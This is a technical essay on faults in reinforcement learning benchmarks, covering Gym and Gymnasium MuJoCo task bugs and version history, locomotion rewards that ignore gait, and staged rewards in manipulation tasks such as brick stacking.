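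*Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (2021), a study of how quickly algorithms had improved, points out that many publications do not specify which version of the Gym tasks they used. Readers of those publications often cannot tell which task was used, and even the name "Ant-v2" is ambiguous unless the paper also names the physics engine.

### How Ant-v4 lost its contact forces

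Version 4 moved the tasks to a new Python interface from DeepMind, which had taken over MuJoCo. The maintainers repaired the contact forces in Ant but left them off by default because, as they explained in the Gym *0.24.0* release notes, switching them on produced "significantly worse performance". They also wrote that version 4 should have the same training curves as version 3.

Andreas Kallinteris noticed that the experiment behind this decision was faulty. Turning on the use_contact_forces setting added 84 inputs to the agent's observation, but it also subtracted the contact cost from the reward. The maintainers had compared returns from two different reward functions and attributed the difference to the inputs.

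Lightrun's *MuJoCo.Ant contact forces being off by default*, a copy of the discussion on GitHub, includes two replies from December 2022. Rodrigo de Lazcano, who had added version 4, agreed that he had overlooked the effect of the contact cost on the return. He called the original justification wrong, apologised, and promised to run new experiments that weekend. But he saw no need for a version 5, because agents learned successfully without contact forces and users could switch them on. A second maintainer proposed adding a note to the documentation to explain the difference between versions.

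The comparison between the two arms was unfair, but this doesn't show that its conclusion was false. The lower return could have had three causes:

- the contact cost itself, which lowers the score of any given behaviour by at most 39 points per episode;
- a change in behaviour, if the agent learned to avoid contact and ran more slowly;
- the additional inputs, which may have made learning harder.

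If "significantly worse" meant a loss of several hundred points, the cost term could explain only a small part of it, and the inputs would remain a plausible explanation. Separating the two causes requires testing all four combinations of with and without the inputs and with and without the cost term. Ant-v4's settings did not allow this, because a single switch changed both.

With default settings, Ant-v4 also preserved the effects of the older fault. Like Ant-v3 on MuJoCo 2.0, it had no contact cost and no information about contact. The promise of matching training curves therefore makes sense for an Ant-v3 with broken contact forces, but not for one running on the engine its code was written for.

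Kallinteris then wrote version 5, released in October 2024. It includes the contact cost by default and replaces the single switch with two independent settings, one for the observation and one for the cost's weight. It also drops the six entries for the fixed world.

| Setup | Contact forces in the observation | Size of observation | Contact cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant-v2 or v3, MuJoCo below 2.0 | 84 entries | 111 | computed |
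| Ant-v2 or v3, MuJoCo 2.0 | 84 zeros | 111 | always 0 |
| Ant-v4, default | none | 27 | left out |
| Ant-v4, use_contact_forces on | 84 entries | 111 | computed |
| Ant-v5, default | 78 entries | 105 | computed |

Other software still reflects the earlier choices. MushroomRL's version of Ant has a use_contact_forces setting that is off by default, and EnvPool offers an Ant-v3 with the 111-number observation.

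Version 4 of Humanoid has no working contact cost. The Humanoid page describes this both as a bug that makes the cost always zero and, in the changelog, as a removal that version 5 reversed. The page's entry for version 4 mentions only the new interface, not the change to the reward. Version 5 restored the cost with the default values of version 3. Someone who kept their software up to date would therefore have trained Humanoid without a contact cost from the adoption of MuJoCo 2.0 until October 2024.

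### Distances measured one step late

The arm in Pusher has seven joints. With default weights, the reward should be

r = −‖object − goal‖ − 0.5‖fingertip − object‖ − 0.1‖a‖²,

where a is the list of joint torques. The two distances should describe the scene after the arm has moved. Until version 5, according to the Farama Foundation's Pusher page, the code took them from the state before the physics step. The torque penalty belonged to the current action, while the distances reflected the results of earlier ones. The page lists no earlier change to the reward, so the error may go back to the first release of the task.

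In the notation of Towers and colleagues, a reward R(s, a, s′) depends on the state s before the action, the action a, and the state s′ after it. The old Pusher used s where the designer meant s′. To see what this changed, let d_t be the total distance penalty in the state at time t. Over an episode of T steps, the intended distance part of the discounted return is

G = −(d₁ + γd₂ + … + γᵀ⁻¹d_T).

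The code instead computed

G′ = −(d₀ + γd₁ + … + γᵀ⁻¹d_{T−1}).

The agent cannot influence d₀, so the first term does not affect which actions are best. Every other distance is multiplied by an extra factor of γ, so with γ = 0.99, distance has 1% less weight relative to torque than the designer intended. The last distance, d_T, is missing, so the final action of an episode can reduce the reward but never increase it.

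For example, suppose the arm can move the object one centimetre closer to the goal by applying a torque of 0.1 at every joint for one step, and that the object then stays there. The torque penalty is 0.1 × 7 × 0.1² = 0.007. Ignoring the fingertip term and discounting, the shorter distance is worth 0.01 for each remaining step. Ten steps before the end, the push should earn 0.1 before the penalty but earned 0.09 in the old code, so it was still worthwhile. On the last step, the net reward should be +0.003 but was −0.007, so the best action was to do nothing. This effect at the end of an episode matters less for a program that handles time limits correctly.

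The lag probably harmed learning more than it harmed the best policy. In any given state, the action affected the old immediate reward only through the torque penalty, so that reward always favoured the weaker action. An agent that considered only the next reward would have learned to keep still. A normal agent had to learn the benefit of a push from its estimate of the next state's value, which is almost uninformative at the start of training. The correction should therefore make learning somewhat faster, as the correction to the survival bonus may have done.

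Reacher, a simpler task in which an arm moves its fingertip to a target, also has a timing fault. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael found that it reports some positions from an out-of-date calculation. This appears to come from a feature of MuJoCo that affected several tasks. The engine stores joint positions and calculates the positions of body parts in space from them, but after a physics step the calculated positions are still those from before the step. Code that reads them at that point is one physics step late. This lag is shorter than the one in Pusher because one action usually covers several physics steps (five in Ant). In Ant and Humanoid, the fault affected the logged coordinates. Each physics step in Ant lasts 0.01 seconds, so at 4 metres per second the ant's logged position was about 4 centimetres behind.

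Such mistakes are easier to see when the code separates the reward from the physics. In Gymnasium's optional FuncEnv interface, the designer writes the two as separate functions, and the reward function receives both the old and the new state. The designer can still use the wrong state, but has to name it in the formula.

### A maze in which reaching the goal earned nothing

AntMaze puts the four-legged ant in a maze and rewards it for reaching a goal. The Farama Foundation adapted it from D4RL and released its version in January 2023. If the user sets continuing_task to true, the goal moves when the ant reaches it and the episode continues, so the ant can reach several goals in one episode.

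In the mode of Gymnasium-Robotics' ant environment that gives the ant a new goal each time it reaches one, the code moved the goal before checking whether the ant was near it. The ant was then far from the new goal, so it received zero reward, just as it did when it had not reached a goal. According to the Farama Foundation's release notes, the reward stayed at zero for the full episode whether or not the ant reached the goal.

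The AntMaze error was the most severe of the computation errors because it removed the whole reward rather than one term. It may also have been among the less harmful for published work, because an agent that never receives a reward makes no progress, and a researcher would notice that sooner than a missing penalty of 0.03. But AntMaze is difficult even when it works, and a weak algorithm would also earn a return of zero, so someone who tested only one algorithm might have blamed the algorithm.

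A second error had the opposite effect and could raise the measured success rate of any policy, including one that did nothing. The program was supposed to reject starting points for the ant that were too close to the goal, but the distance check left out maze_size_scaling, the factor that converts the maze's grid into the simulator's units of length. As a result, the ant could start in a terminal state and succeed without moving.

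Both corrections came out on 18 September 2023 in version 4 of AntMaze, about eight months after the task's first release in the library. The maintainers now calculate the reward before moving the goal. They also added a logged success value and a setting called reset_target, which makes the user choose between two tasks that the old option had not distinguished. If reset_target is on, the goal moves after each success, which trains the ant to keep travelling; if it is off, the goal stays in place and the ant learns to reach it and stay, because it collects reward for as long as it remains nearby.

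### Mislabelled and unweighted logs

At each step, a Gymnasium task returns a reward and a dictionary called info. In the MuJoCo tasks, info contains the separate terms of the reward, so researchers can see whether a robot scores well because it runs fast or because it stays upright. Several of these entries were wrong before version 5 of the tasks, but the errors did not affect the reward the agent received.

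In Ant, the logged control cost was sometimes the contact cost instead. In the earlier worked example, where the ant runs at half torque, the control cost is 1 per step and the contact cost is about 0.01. A researcher reading the faulty log would conclude that the ant used almost no effort. In Pusher, the logged torque penalty left out its weight of 0.1, so every value was ten times too large. With a torque of 1 at each joint, the true penalty is 0.7, but the log showed 7. Pusher's log also lacked the term for the distance between fingertip and object.

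Humanoid's reward entries had different names from those in the other tasks. For example, the entry for forward speed was reward_linvel in Humanoid but reward_forward in Ant. The values were correct, but a script written for Ant would not have found them. Version 5 gave the tasks common names.

An older version of the Farama Foundation's documentation for the Ant environment defined the forward reward as the position before the action minus the position after it, divided by the elapsed time. That formula would reward the ant for running backwards. The current page corrects the order of subtraction. The documentation error didn't affect agents trained in the existing environment, but a programmer who rebuilt the task from the old page could have copied it.

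With correct logs, one could add up the logged terms at every step and compare the sum with the reward. The old Pusher would have failed this test immediately, because one term was missing and another was unscaled. The test would not have caught the zero contact cost, the late distances or the AntMaze error, because in each case the log and the reward came from the same wrong calculation and could therefore agree.

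### New versions instead of corrections in place

These corrections follow a rule from Gym's first year. In *OpenAI Gym*, Brockman, Cheung and colleagues (2016) guaranteed that any change to a task would come with a higher version number, because results from before and after the change would otherwise be incomparable. If CartPole-v0 changed, for example, it would become CartPole-v1. The MuJoCo tasks have since gone through six versions, and the Farama Foundation summarised their history when it announced the latest.

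| Version | Released | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2016 | first release |
| 1 | soon after | corrected configuration errors; raised the time limit of the robot tasks to 1,000 steps, except in Pusher |
| 2 | 2018 | moved to mujoco-py and MuJoCo 1.5 |
| 3 | 2018 | let users change reward weights and other settings; no version 3 of Pusher |
| 4 | May 2022 | moved to DeepMind's interface; removed some settings; no contact cost by default in Ant or Humanoid |
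| 5 | October 2024 | corrected the survival bonus, contact costs, Pusher distances and logs; restored and extended the settings |

Version 5 of the MuJoCo tasks is still the newest. The Farama Foundation's notes for Gymnasium 1.3.0, released in April 2026, list no new MuJoCo tasks. In that release, the maintainers applied the versioning rule to Taxi, a small grid game, by renaming it Taxi-v4 after correcting its rain setting.

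Gym's version numbers keep results comparable only if they change whenever the task does, and twice they did not. MuJoCo 2.0, which Gym's maintainers did not control, altered Ant and Humanoid. Gym 0.21, released in October 2021, slightly changed the robot model in versions 2 and 3 of Humanoid. The maintainers now warn that training results from before and after that release are not comparable. A score for "Humanoid-v3" can therefore come from at least two robot models, and its reward may or may not include a contact cost.

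New releases can also introduce faults. Gym 0.24.0 was the first to include version 4 of the MuJoCo tasks. Seven weeks later, in the Farama Foundation's *Gym Release Notes*, the maintainers strongly discouraged using either 0.24.0 or the next release because of large bugs in the library. AntMaze-v5 came out on 8 October 2024 with names that pointed to the wrong code, and the maintainers corrected the error six days later.

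Correcting a task in place would avoid these parallel versions, but users could no longer reproduce old results, and anyone who did not read the release notes would miss the change. This problem arose when Meta-World's developers overwrote its reward functions. The Farama Foundation avoids it by keeping the faulty tasks available. In June 2025 the maintainers moved versions 2 and 3 out of Gymnasium because mujoco-py was holding back support for newer releases of Python, but researchers can still install them through Gymnasium-Robotics.

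Releasing a new version of a task leaves old and new scores under nearly the same name. A researcher who moves from Ant-v4 to Ant-v5 has to rerun every algorithm in the comparison, because the observation has grown from 27 numbers to 105 and the reward has an extra term. Libraries built on the tasks need new versions too. The Farama Foundation rebuilt and renumbered MaMuJoCo to use version 5 of the tasks. MaMuJoCo is a set of tasks in which several agents control one robot. The scale of the control cost also changed in the foundation's version of Humanoid that scores speed and effort separately, according to its *mo humanoid* page.

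The maintainers first answered the Ant-v4 complaint with a plan for a note in the documentation, partly because a new version would have forced people to repeat experiments over a term worth at most 39 points. They waited until there were enough corrections to justify version 5. This spared users several smaller upgrades, but it left the known error in Ant-v4's default for another 22 months, while researchers continued to publish scores using that default.

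## Locomotion rewards that pay for speed whatever the gait

The errors in the previous section came from code that didn't compute the intended formula. A locomotion reward can also go wrong when the code is correct but the formula omits something the designer cared about. Many locomotion tasks reward forward speed and subtract a small penalty for effort. Neither term measures the robot's gait, even though a task named after walking or running implies a particular one.

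### HalfCheetah on its back

HalfCheetah is a simulated robot with a torso, two legs and six motorised joints, and it can move only in a vertical plane. *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (2022) describes the goal as running forward as fast as possible and gives the usual reward,

r = v − 0.1‖a‖²,

where v and a stand for forward speed and torques, as for Ant. Every episode lasts 1,000 steps of 0.05 seconds, even if the robot falls.

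A cheetah that slides on its back can score well on both terms. At 3 metres per second, with half of full torque on every joint, it earns 3 − 0.1 × 6 × 0.5² = 2.85 per step. A cheetah that walks upright at 1 metre per second with a quarter of full torque earns 0.96, about a third as much. The effort term does little to discourage thrashing, because full torque on all six joints subtracts 0.6 per step, which the robot can offset by moving 0.6 metres per second faster.

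Whether this is a specification error depends on how literally we take the goal. A fast slide is a good way to move "as fast as possible", but it isn't running. The corrections in version 5 of the task didn't add an orientation term, so the maintainers seem content with the formula.

The reward discourages falls indirectly, because a fallen robot usually slows down. *GEP-PG* (2018), a paper on exploration methods, reports that a cheetah running too fast may fall, so performance drops suddenly near the optimum. Although the fastest gait may well be upright, a robot that lands on its back early in training can raise its return by learning to push itself along, and may lose reward while learning to get up. Sliding would then be a local optimum, as standing still is in Humanoid. A published HalfCheetah score does not show whether the robot ran upright or slid on its back.

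HalfCheetah's reward depends only on speed and effort, so researchers who need to know whether the robot has flipped onto its back have had to add that information themselves. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) studies agents that must learn without a person resetting them after every attempt. Its version of HalfCheetah has a label, separate from the reward, that marks any flipped state as irreversible, and the robot stays on its back until it requests a reset.

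The speed term in that paper's reward is also wrong as printed. The cheetah should run at a target speed between 3 and 8 metres per second, and the paper gives the reward as 0.95(8 − v)/8 + 0.05(6 − ‖a‖²)/6, where v is the robot's velocity. As written, the formula would give a motionless cheetah the maximum of 1 and one running at 8 metres per second at most 0.05. The formula doesn't contain the target speed, so v probably stands for the difference between the actual and target speeds. Even with that correction, an upside-down cheetah moving at the right speed would earn the full reward.

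### Bounded rewards in the DeepMind Control Suite

In the DeepMind Control Suite, by contrast, rewards in all but one family of tasks lie between 0 and 1 and are close to 1 near the goal, according to *dm_control* (2020), the paper on the suite's software. The tasks have no terminal states, which rules out the errors with falls and survival bonuses described earlier.

Most of the rewards use a function called tolerance, which returns 1 if a measurement is inside a desired range. Outside the range, the value falls towards 0 over a distance called the margin, which the designer chooses. To require several things at once, the designer multiplies their tolerances.

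*Task Aware Dreamer for Task Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a simplified version of the reward for Walker, a two-legged robot that should walk:

r = tolerance(height, (1.2, ∞)) × tolerance(speed, (1, ∞)).

The torso should be at least 1.2 metres high and the robot should move at 1 metre per second or more. This example assumes that the height factor falls linearly to 0 at 0.6 metres and the speed factor falls linearly to 0 at a standstill. The last column of the table shows the reward the robot would get if the designer had averaged the two factors instead of multiplying them.

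| Behaviour | Height | Speed | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking upright | 1.3 m | 1 m/s | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 |
| Standing still | 1.3 m | 0 m/s | 1 × 0 = 0 | 0.5 |
| Running in a crouch | 0.9 m | 3 m/s | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Sliding along the floor | 0.3 m | 3 m/s | 0 × 1 = 0 | 0.5 |
| Hopping on one leg | 1.3 m | 1 m/s | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 |

Multiplying the two terms gives the robot no reward unless it makes some progress on both requirements, whereas with an average it can get half the reward by meeting one and ignoring the other. The reward for speed also has an upper limit, so the crouching robot gains nothing by going faster than 1 metre per second. In HalfCheetah's reward, which has no such limit, enough extra speed can offset any fixed penalty.

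Multiplication makes early learning harder. A robot lying on the floor has a height factor of 0, so it receives no reward for moving until it has raised itself. Designers can reduce this problem with wide margins, but a wide height margin also gives more reward for crouching.

The last row of the table shows what the reward still leaves out. A robot that hops on one leg and drags the other earns the same reward as one that walks, provided it keeps its torso up. So does a robot that uses full torque at every joint or shakes violently, because the formula has no effort term. Bounding a reward and multiplying its factors prevents the robot from trading one requirement for another, but the designer still has to list the requirements.

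*Task Aware Dreamer* gives the reward for the suite's own cheetah as a single factor, tolerance(speed, (10, ∞)), which does not include height or orientation. If the factor falls linearly to 0 at a standstill, a cheetah moving at 5 metres per second receives 0.5 whether it is on its feet or on its back. The bounded version therefore rewards speed regardless of posture, as the Gym version does.

The same paper builds extra cheetah tasks by changing the quantity inside the tolerance. One is meant to make the robot move backwards by flipping, but the formula rewards only backward angular momentum, a measure of how strongly the body is rotating. A cheetah that somersaulted on the spot would satisfy it.

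### Swimmer

Swimmer is a chain of three sticks in a viscous fluid, with two motorised joints. Its reward is its forward speed minus a negligible penalty for effort, so the total reward for an episode measures how far it swam. For years, standard reinforcement learning algorithms did badly on this task, while simpler methods that only try variations of a policy and keep those with the highest total reward did well. Researchers have attributed the standard algorithms' poor results to either the reward function or the training algorithm.

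Franceschetti, Lacoux and colleagues (2022) report in *Making Reinforcement Learning Work on Swimmer* that direct policy search easily gave returns above 300, while deep reinforcement learning barely reached 100 and often got stuck at about 40. The best result they found in the literature was 362, from the random search of Mania and colleagues.

The best swimmers moved like a snake at a steady speed. Others threw the tail forward for an initial burst of speed, then made little progress. A third group folded into a U shape and stopped. The task measures speed at the neck, the joint nearest the front, because that was simpler to compute than the speed of the centre of mass. Throwing the tail forward also jerks the neck forward.

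With a discount factor of 0.99, a common choice, the initial burst can count for more than everything that follows. The last step of a 1,000-step episode counts only about 0.00004 times as much as the first. Suppose a snake-like swimmer earns 0.3 at every step, while a tail-thrower earns 1 at each of the first 40 steps and nothing afterwards. The tail-thrower's discounted total is about 33, and the swimmer's is about 30.

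| Discount factor | Snake-like swimmer | Tail-thrower |
|---|---|---|
| none | 300 | 40 |
| 0.9999 | 285 | 40 |
| 0.99 | 30 | 33 |

An agent trained with a discount factor of 0.99 should therefore prefer to throw its tail. Franceschetti and colleagues write that the algorithms found the best behaviour for the objective they were given. Researchers then reported the undiscounted return, on which that behaviour scores poorly.

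To test this, they left the speed sensor at the neck and raised the discount factor to 0.9999. Four standard algorithms (TRPO, TD3, SAC and TQC) then scored above 300, though two of them were unstable. *Policy Evaluation Networks* (2020) had already attributed the problem to discounting. Its method trained a network on 2,000 example policies to predict a policy's undiscounted return, then improved five randomly chosen policies by following the network's predictions. All five finished above DDPG, SAC and TD3, which used discounting. This result fits the explanation, but the method also differed from those three algorithms in other ways.

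The rival explanation is that the sensor is in the wrong place. Franceschetti and colleagues acknowledge that Wang and Ba had fixed the task differently in 2019, by moving the sensor from the neck to the head. Throwing the tail then has little effect on the measured speed. PETS, an algorithm that plans a short way ahead with a learned model of the physics, scored about 30 on the original task after 200,000 steps of experience and 326 on the altered task after only 50,000. SAC rose from 23 to 205, but TD3 reached only 72 and TRPO 48 within that amount of training.

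These results are compatible. The tail throw benefits the agent only if the sensor registers it and the agent weights early rewards much more heavily than late ones, so removing either condition should discourage it. Neither group tested all four combinations of sensor position and discount factor, which would show how much each contributes.

The discount factor seems to be the more basic cause. The neck's forward speed, added up over an episode, gives the distance the neck travelled. The neck can never be more than one body length from the rest of the body, so a swimmer cannot use the sensor to inflate its undiscounted return by more than that. Undiscounted return ranks the snake-like swimmer first, as the reward function's designer intended. The sensor's position becomes a serious problem only when an agent discounts heavily or plans over a short horizon. Raising the discount factor would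 not help a planner such as PETS if its plans still covered only a few seconds, so moving the sensor may be the more practical repair.

The dispute affects published comparisons. Swimmer was popular in papers that compared reinforcement learning with evolutionary methods, or combined the two, because the difference in scores was so large. Franceschetti and colleagues list nine such papers, including one that Olivier Sigaud, a member of their group, co-wrote. They conclude that readers should disregard the reinforcement learning results for Swimmer in those papers, because a single badly chosen setting produced them. The results on other tasks may still hold.

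### Learning to Run, 2017

Kidziński, Mohanty and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Run challenge*, observe that successful policies for Gym's two-legged running tasks typically show "substantial visual artifacts and non-naturalistic gaits". They suspected another cause, the motors, because Gym's robots apply torque directly to frictionless joints, whereas people move with muscles that respond after a delay and can only pull. They thought that giving the simulated body realistic muscles might make its movement realistic too.

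Their 2017 contest put this to the test, and further contests followed in 2018 (AI for Prosthetics) and 2019 (Learn to Move). Entrants had to control a model of the human pelvis and legs with 18 muscles. It could move only in a vertical plane, over a course with soft balls fixed to the ground. An episode lasted 10 seconds, or until the pelvis fell below 0.65 metres. The score was

X(T) − λ ∫ √L(t) dt,

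where X(T) is the distance covered in metres by the end of the run, and L(t) is the sum of the squared ligament forces at time t. Ligaments resist extreme joint angles, so the second term should have discouraged movements that would injure a person.

The organisers set λ to 10⁻⁷, which they later wrote was far lower than they had intended, because of a mistake in the system. If the ligaments pulled with a combined force of 10,000 newtons for the whole 10 seconds, the penalty would be 10⁻⁷ × 10,000 × 10 = 0.01, or one centimetre of distance. The highest score was about 46 metres, so the contest in effect rewarded distance alone.

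It attracted 442 teams. Kidziński, Mohanty and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Run challenge solutions*, collect the accounts of eight of them, several of which describe odd gaits:

- Michalewski, Miłoś and Osiński first obtained agents that jumped like kangaroos, with both legs moving together. Later agents walked or ran but never bent one of the legs.
- Pavlov, Kolesnikov and Plis found that without a correction, their model sometimes used the muscles of one leg and let the other leg follow.
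- The agent that Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained began to step on large obstacles deliberately and use them as stepping stones.

Most of these behaviours probably appeared because the agents failed to find others that the reward ranked higher. Michalewski and colleagues left the reward unchanged and got rid of the kangaroo jumps by making the agent hold each action for several steps, so that it explored more widely. They then added a reward for bending the knees, which improved the walking style and made training much faster. Pavlov and colleagues gave their agent mirror images of its own experience, so that whatever it learned about one leg also applied to the other. With this change, it scored higher and looked better.

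Not every addition worked. When Michalewski and colleagues explicitly penalised falls, they got an extremely cautious agent that always finished the episode but moved much more slowly. Stelmaszczyk and Jarosik penalised straight legs and a pelvis ahead of the head to make the model lean forward. When they also tried a small survival bonus, one algorithm learned to stand still.

After the contest, the organisers ran the submitted controllers on flat ground and compared their joint angles with recordings of 20 people running at 4 metres per second. The legs broadly followed the human pattern, extending to push off and then flexing to swing forward. But the hips moved through a wider range than a person's, and the knees were too bent when the foot landed. The knee bent most about 80% of the way through a stride, compared with 65% in people.

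Realistic muscles had therefore helped less than the organisers hoped. The organisers suggested that the model needed hips that could swing sideways, and that the reward could include energy use. The mistake in λ may also explain the hip movement. The simulated ligaments engaged only at large joint angles, so a penalty of the intended size would have acted on this kind of movement.

### AI for Prosthetics, 2018

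The organisers made both of these changes for the second contest. Kidziński, Ong and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics*, describe a model that could move in three dimensions, with additional hip muscles and a prosthesis in place of the right lower leg. They also stopped rewarding distance. In the first round the model had to move at 3 metres per second, and each step earned 9 − (v − 3)². In the second round the requested speed and direction changed about three times per run, and each step earned

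10 − (speed error forwards)² − (speed error sideways)² − 0.001 × (sum of squared muscle activations).

The organisers added the last term, which replaced the ligament penalty, to keep the movement as natural as possible. It was again very small. The model had 19 muscles and an activation cannot exceed 1, so the term could reduce the reward by at most 0.019 per step, or 19 points per episode. *Catalyst.RL* (2019), by the team that came third, gives the maximum score as 10,000.

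| Contest round | Score for standing still for 10 seconds | Size of the penalty meant to improve the gait |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | about 0 metres | 0.01 metres for a steady ligament force of 10,000 newtons |
| 2018, round 1 | 0 points | no penalty |
| 2018, round 2 | about 8,440 points | at most 19 points |

The figure of 8,440 assumes that the requested speed stays at its starting value of 1.25 metres per second, which gives a motionless model a speed error of 1.25² = 1.56 per step. So a model that balanced without moving would have earned most of the available points. In the first round, the constant of 9 exactly cancelled a motionless model's error. The top ten teams in the second round scored between 9,809 and 9,981, so they all followed the requested velocity closely.

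Rewarding models for matching a velocity did not determine their gait, and neither had rewarding them for maximising distance. The winning team, led by Bo Zhou, reported that models trained from scratch to walk slowly would walk sideways like a crab, bump along or drag one leg. The team wrote that none of these gaits was natural but that they were "nearly indistinguishable in the rewards". This follows from the formula, since the rewards for two gaits with the same velocity can differ only in the effort term.

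The changes of speed and direction penalised strange gaits, which the effort term could not do. Zhou and colleagues found that these gaits worked at a constant speed but were unstable, and that the model tended to fall when the requested velocity changed. A fall ended the episode and forfeited up to 10 points for every remaining step. The organisers therefore did not have to describe a good gait. This only works for faults that make a robot fall, and an ugly but stable gait would have lost almost no points.

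Many entrants used their own knowledge of how people walk to shape the training reward, pick out promising agents by eye, or train in stages from simple movements to harder ones. One team started from recordings of human movement and came seventh with about 100 hours of processor time, while the top-ten entry that used the most processor time took 130,000 hours. The natural-looking gaits in this contest are therefore weak evidence that the official reward favours natural gaits, because entrants could add that preference themselves in training.

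### Adding terms for posture and smoothness

The direct remedy is to measure more aspects of the movement. *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation* includes terms for the height and angle of the body in Hopper's reward, but its HalfCheetah reward measures only speed and effort. Other researchers have added posture terms to HalfCheetah's reward in two ways.

*Nested Mixture of Experts* (2020) multiplies the cheetah's speed reward by a tolerance for the angle of the body. The tolerance is 1 when the angle is between −0.35 and 0.35 radians, or about 20 degrees either way, and its margin is zero, so it drops straight to 0 outside that range. An upright cheetah moving at 3 metres per second earns 0.3, and one on its back earns nothing at any speed. The sharp cutoff could also leave legitimate movement unrewarded, because a cheetah that pitches 21 degrees during a fast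 stride earns nothing for that step.

*FlowOpt Policy* (2026), a paper on planning, adds penalties instead. It rewards forward speed but subtracts 3φ² for a body angle of φ radians, and subtracts a further penalty if the torso sinks more than 0.3 metres below its resting height. A cheetah on its back has an angle of π, so it loses 3π² ≈ 29.6 per step, more than any realistic speed could make up. A cheetah leaning 20 degrees loses only 0.37. This version is gentler than a sharp boundary, but the trade-off between posture and speed now depends on a weight that the designer has to choose. The penalty could also apply to an upright cheetah. If the code counts the angle continuously, a cheetah that has somersaulted once and landed on its feet has an angle of 2π and would lose about 118 at every later step.

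Weights become harder to choose as a reward gains more terms. *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026) takes twelve DeepMind Control Suite tasks, including the cheetah and Walker, and adds a penalty equal to the sum of the actions' absolute values, to encourage efficient movement. For a cheetah using half of full torque, the penalty is 3 per step, while the task reward is at most 1. If a designer added the two with equal weight, the best policy would be to do nothing. The paper treats the penalty as an auxiliary term in a two-stage curriculum, a training schedule that changes the reward as the agent learns.

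Newer suites for training legged robots, such as Isaac Lab and MuJoCo Playground, usually reward the robot for matching a requested velocity, as AI for Prosthetics did. They also add many small terms to discourage specific unwanted behaviours. For example, a penalty on vertical speed discourages bouncing, a penalty on abrupt changes between successive actions discourages shaking, and a bonus for keeping each foot in the air long enough discourages shuffling. These terms matter more for a real robot than for a simulated score, because shaking can damage real motors but lowers the simulated score only if the reward penalises it.

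Such a list covers only the behaviours that somebody has seen or imagined. The scripted robot hops backwards and still scores well on HumanoidBench. It is upright and moves at the right speed in the right direction, so a designer who wanted to rule it out would have to measure which way it faces and how it uses its feet. Each new term also needs a weight, and a sensible term with the wrong weight may have no effect, as happened with the ligament penalty of 2017.

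Leziart and colleagues avoid some of this weighting by enforcing the constraints with random terminations. Extra speed cannot offset a termination in the same step, but a movement with a small risk of termination can be worthwhile if the expected reward is large enough. The designer must still decide which movements to forbid.

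## Staged rewards and success tests in manipulation tasks

To move an object, a robot arm has to reach it, grasp it, lift it and put it down in the right place, in that order. Designers often turn these steps into a staged reward, a dense reward that rises with each stage. The published score usually comes from a separate success test.

A staged reward is faulty if the arm can meet a stage's condition without doing what the stage is meant to reward, or if staying in an early stage earns more than finishing the task. A success test is faulty if it passes an attempt that did not complete the task or fails one that did.

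### The arm that flipped the brick

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on a second one. Each attempt lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. The arm learned nothing from a sparse reward of 1 for stacked bricks, so they added rewards for the earlier stages.

| Stage | Condition | Reward per step |
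|---|---|---|
| Approach | fingers still away from the first brick | 0 to 0.125, rising as they get closer |
| Reach | fingers inside a box around the first brick | 0.125 |
| Grasp and carry | first brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 to 0.5, rising as it nears its place on the second brick |
| Stack | first brick in place on the second | 1 |

The arm learned to stack with the full set of rewards, but got no further than grasping when it received fixed rewards for reaching and grasping and none for getting closer.

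While designing these rewards, Popov and colleagues ran into three failures. In one, the arm grasped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. In another, it held on to the brick because it would lose the grasping reward before it began receiving the stacking reward. In the third, it flipped the brick over because the code calculated the grasping reward from the wrong point on the brick.

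According to Krakovna and colleagues, the reward depends on the height of the brick's underside. If the arm turns the brick upside down, the underside faces upwards, one brick's height above the table, and the arm can collect the reward without holding anything. A designer might assume that the arm can raise the underside only by lifting the brick, because the underside is at height zero when the brick stands upright on the table.

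Krakovna and colleagues describe the height of the brick's underside as the reward for stacking, while the original paper places the mistake in the reward for grasping. Krakovna and colleagues add that a fuller specification would require the brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick. The flip has become a standard example of specification gaming, but it is weak evidence about published benchmarks because the designers caught the error during development.

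The arm that did not release the brick is a different kind of case. Suppose the arm loses 0.5 reward per step, compared with holding on, during the ten steps it takes to lower the brick, and the stack then earns 1 per step. The arm loses 5 in total and then gains 0.5 per step over holding on, so it breaks even after ten more steps. With the published values, stacking would therefore earn more whenever more than 20 steps remained. An arm that still held on would be stuck in a local optimum, like the Humanoid that stands still.

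Another mistake in the paper is that its printed formula for the full reward bases the carrying reward on the distance between the first brick and the fingers. The paper correctly defines this reward earlier using the distance between the two bricks. The distance from the brick to the fingers is close to zero whenever the arm is holding the brick, so a program written from the printed formula would give almost the full 0.5 for holding the brick anywhere above 3 cm. The trained arms did learn to stack, so the original code was probably correct.

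### When hovering earns more than finishing

Popov and colleagues let every episode run for 150 steps, so an arm that stacked the bricks early kept earning a reward of 1 per step. Suppose a designer keeps the same stage rewards but ends the episode as soon as the bricks are stacked.

After 30 steps, the arm is holding the brick just above its place and earning 0.45 per step. If it places the brick on the next step, it receives 1 and the episode ends. If it hovers for the remaining 120 steps, it receives 120 × 0.45 = 54. Discounting doesn't change the order. With γ = 0.99, hovering is worth

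0.45 × (1 − 0.99¹²⁰) / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 31.5.

The arm therefore earns the most reward by nearly finishing the task and then waiting. Unlike the Humanoid that stands still, it has learned the highest-reward behaviour, so the error is in the reward function.

The designer could make the final reward larger, but it would have to exceed the value of hovering, which is 0.45 / (1 − γ) for a program that handles time limits correctly. That is 45 when the discount factor γ is 0.99 and 450 when it is 0.999. The designer doesn't know which discount factor users will choose, so a final reward large enough for one user may be too small for another.

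Another remedy is to keep the episode running after success, as Popov and colleagues did. Placing the brick immediately then earns 120, or 70.1 with discounting, which is more than hovering earns in either case. The dense version of FetchReach, a Gymnasium-Robotics task in which an arm moves its gripper to a target point, also never ends episodes early. Its reward is the negative distance to the target, so the arm does best to reach the target quickly and stay there.

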